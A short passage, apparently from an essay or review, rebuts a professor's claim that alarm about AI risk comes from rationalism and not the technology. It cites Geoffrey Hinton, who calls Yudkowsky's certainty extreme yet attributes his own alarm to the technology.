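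The professor also supports this history by pointing out that Chinese companies and American executives with few ties to rationalism, such as Huang, sound much less alarmed. This suggests that the alarm comes from rationalism, not the technology. But the comparison leaves out Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks Yudkowsky's certainty is extreme and attributes his own alarm to the technology.
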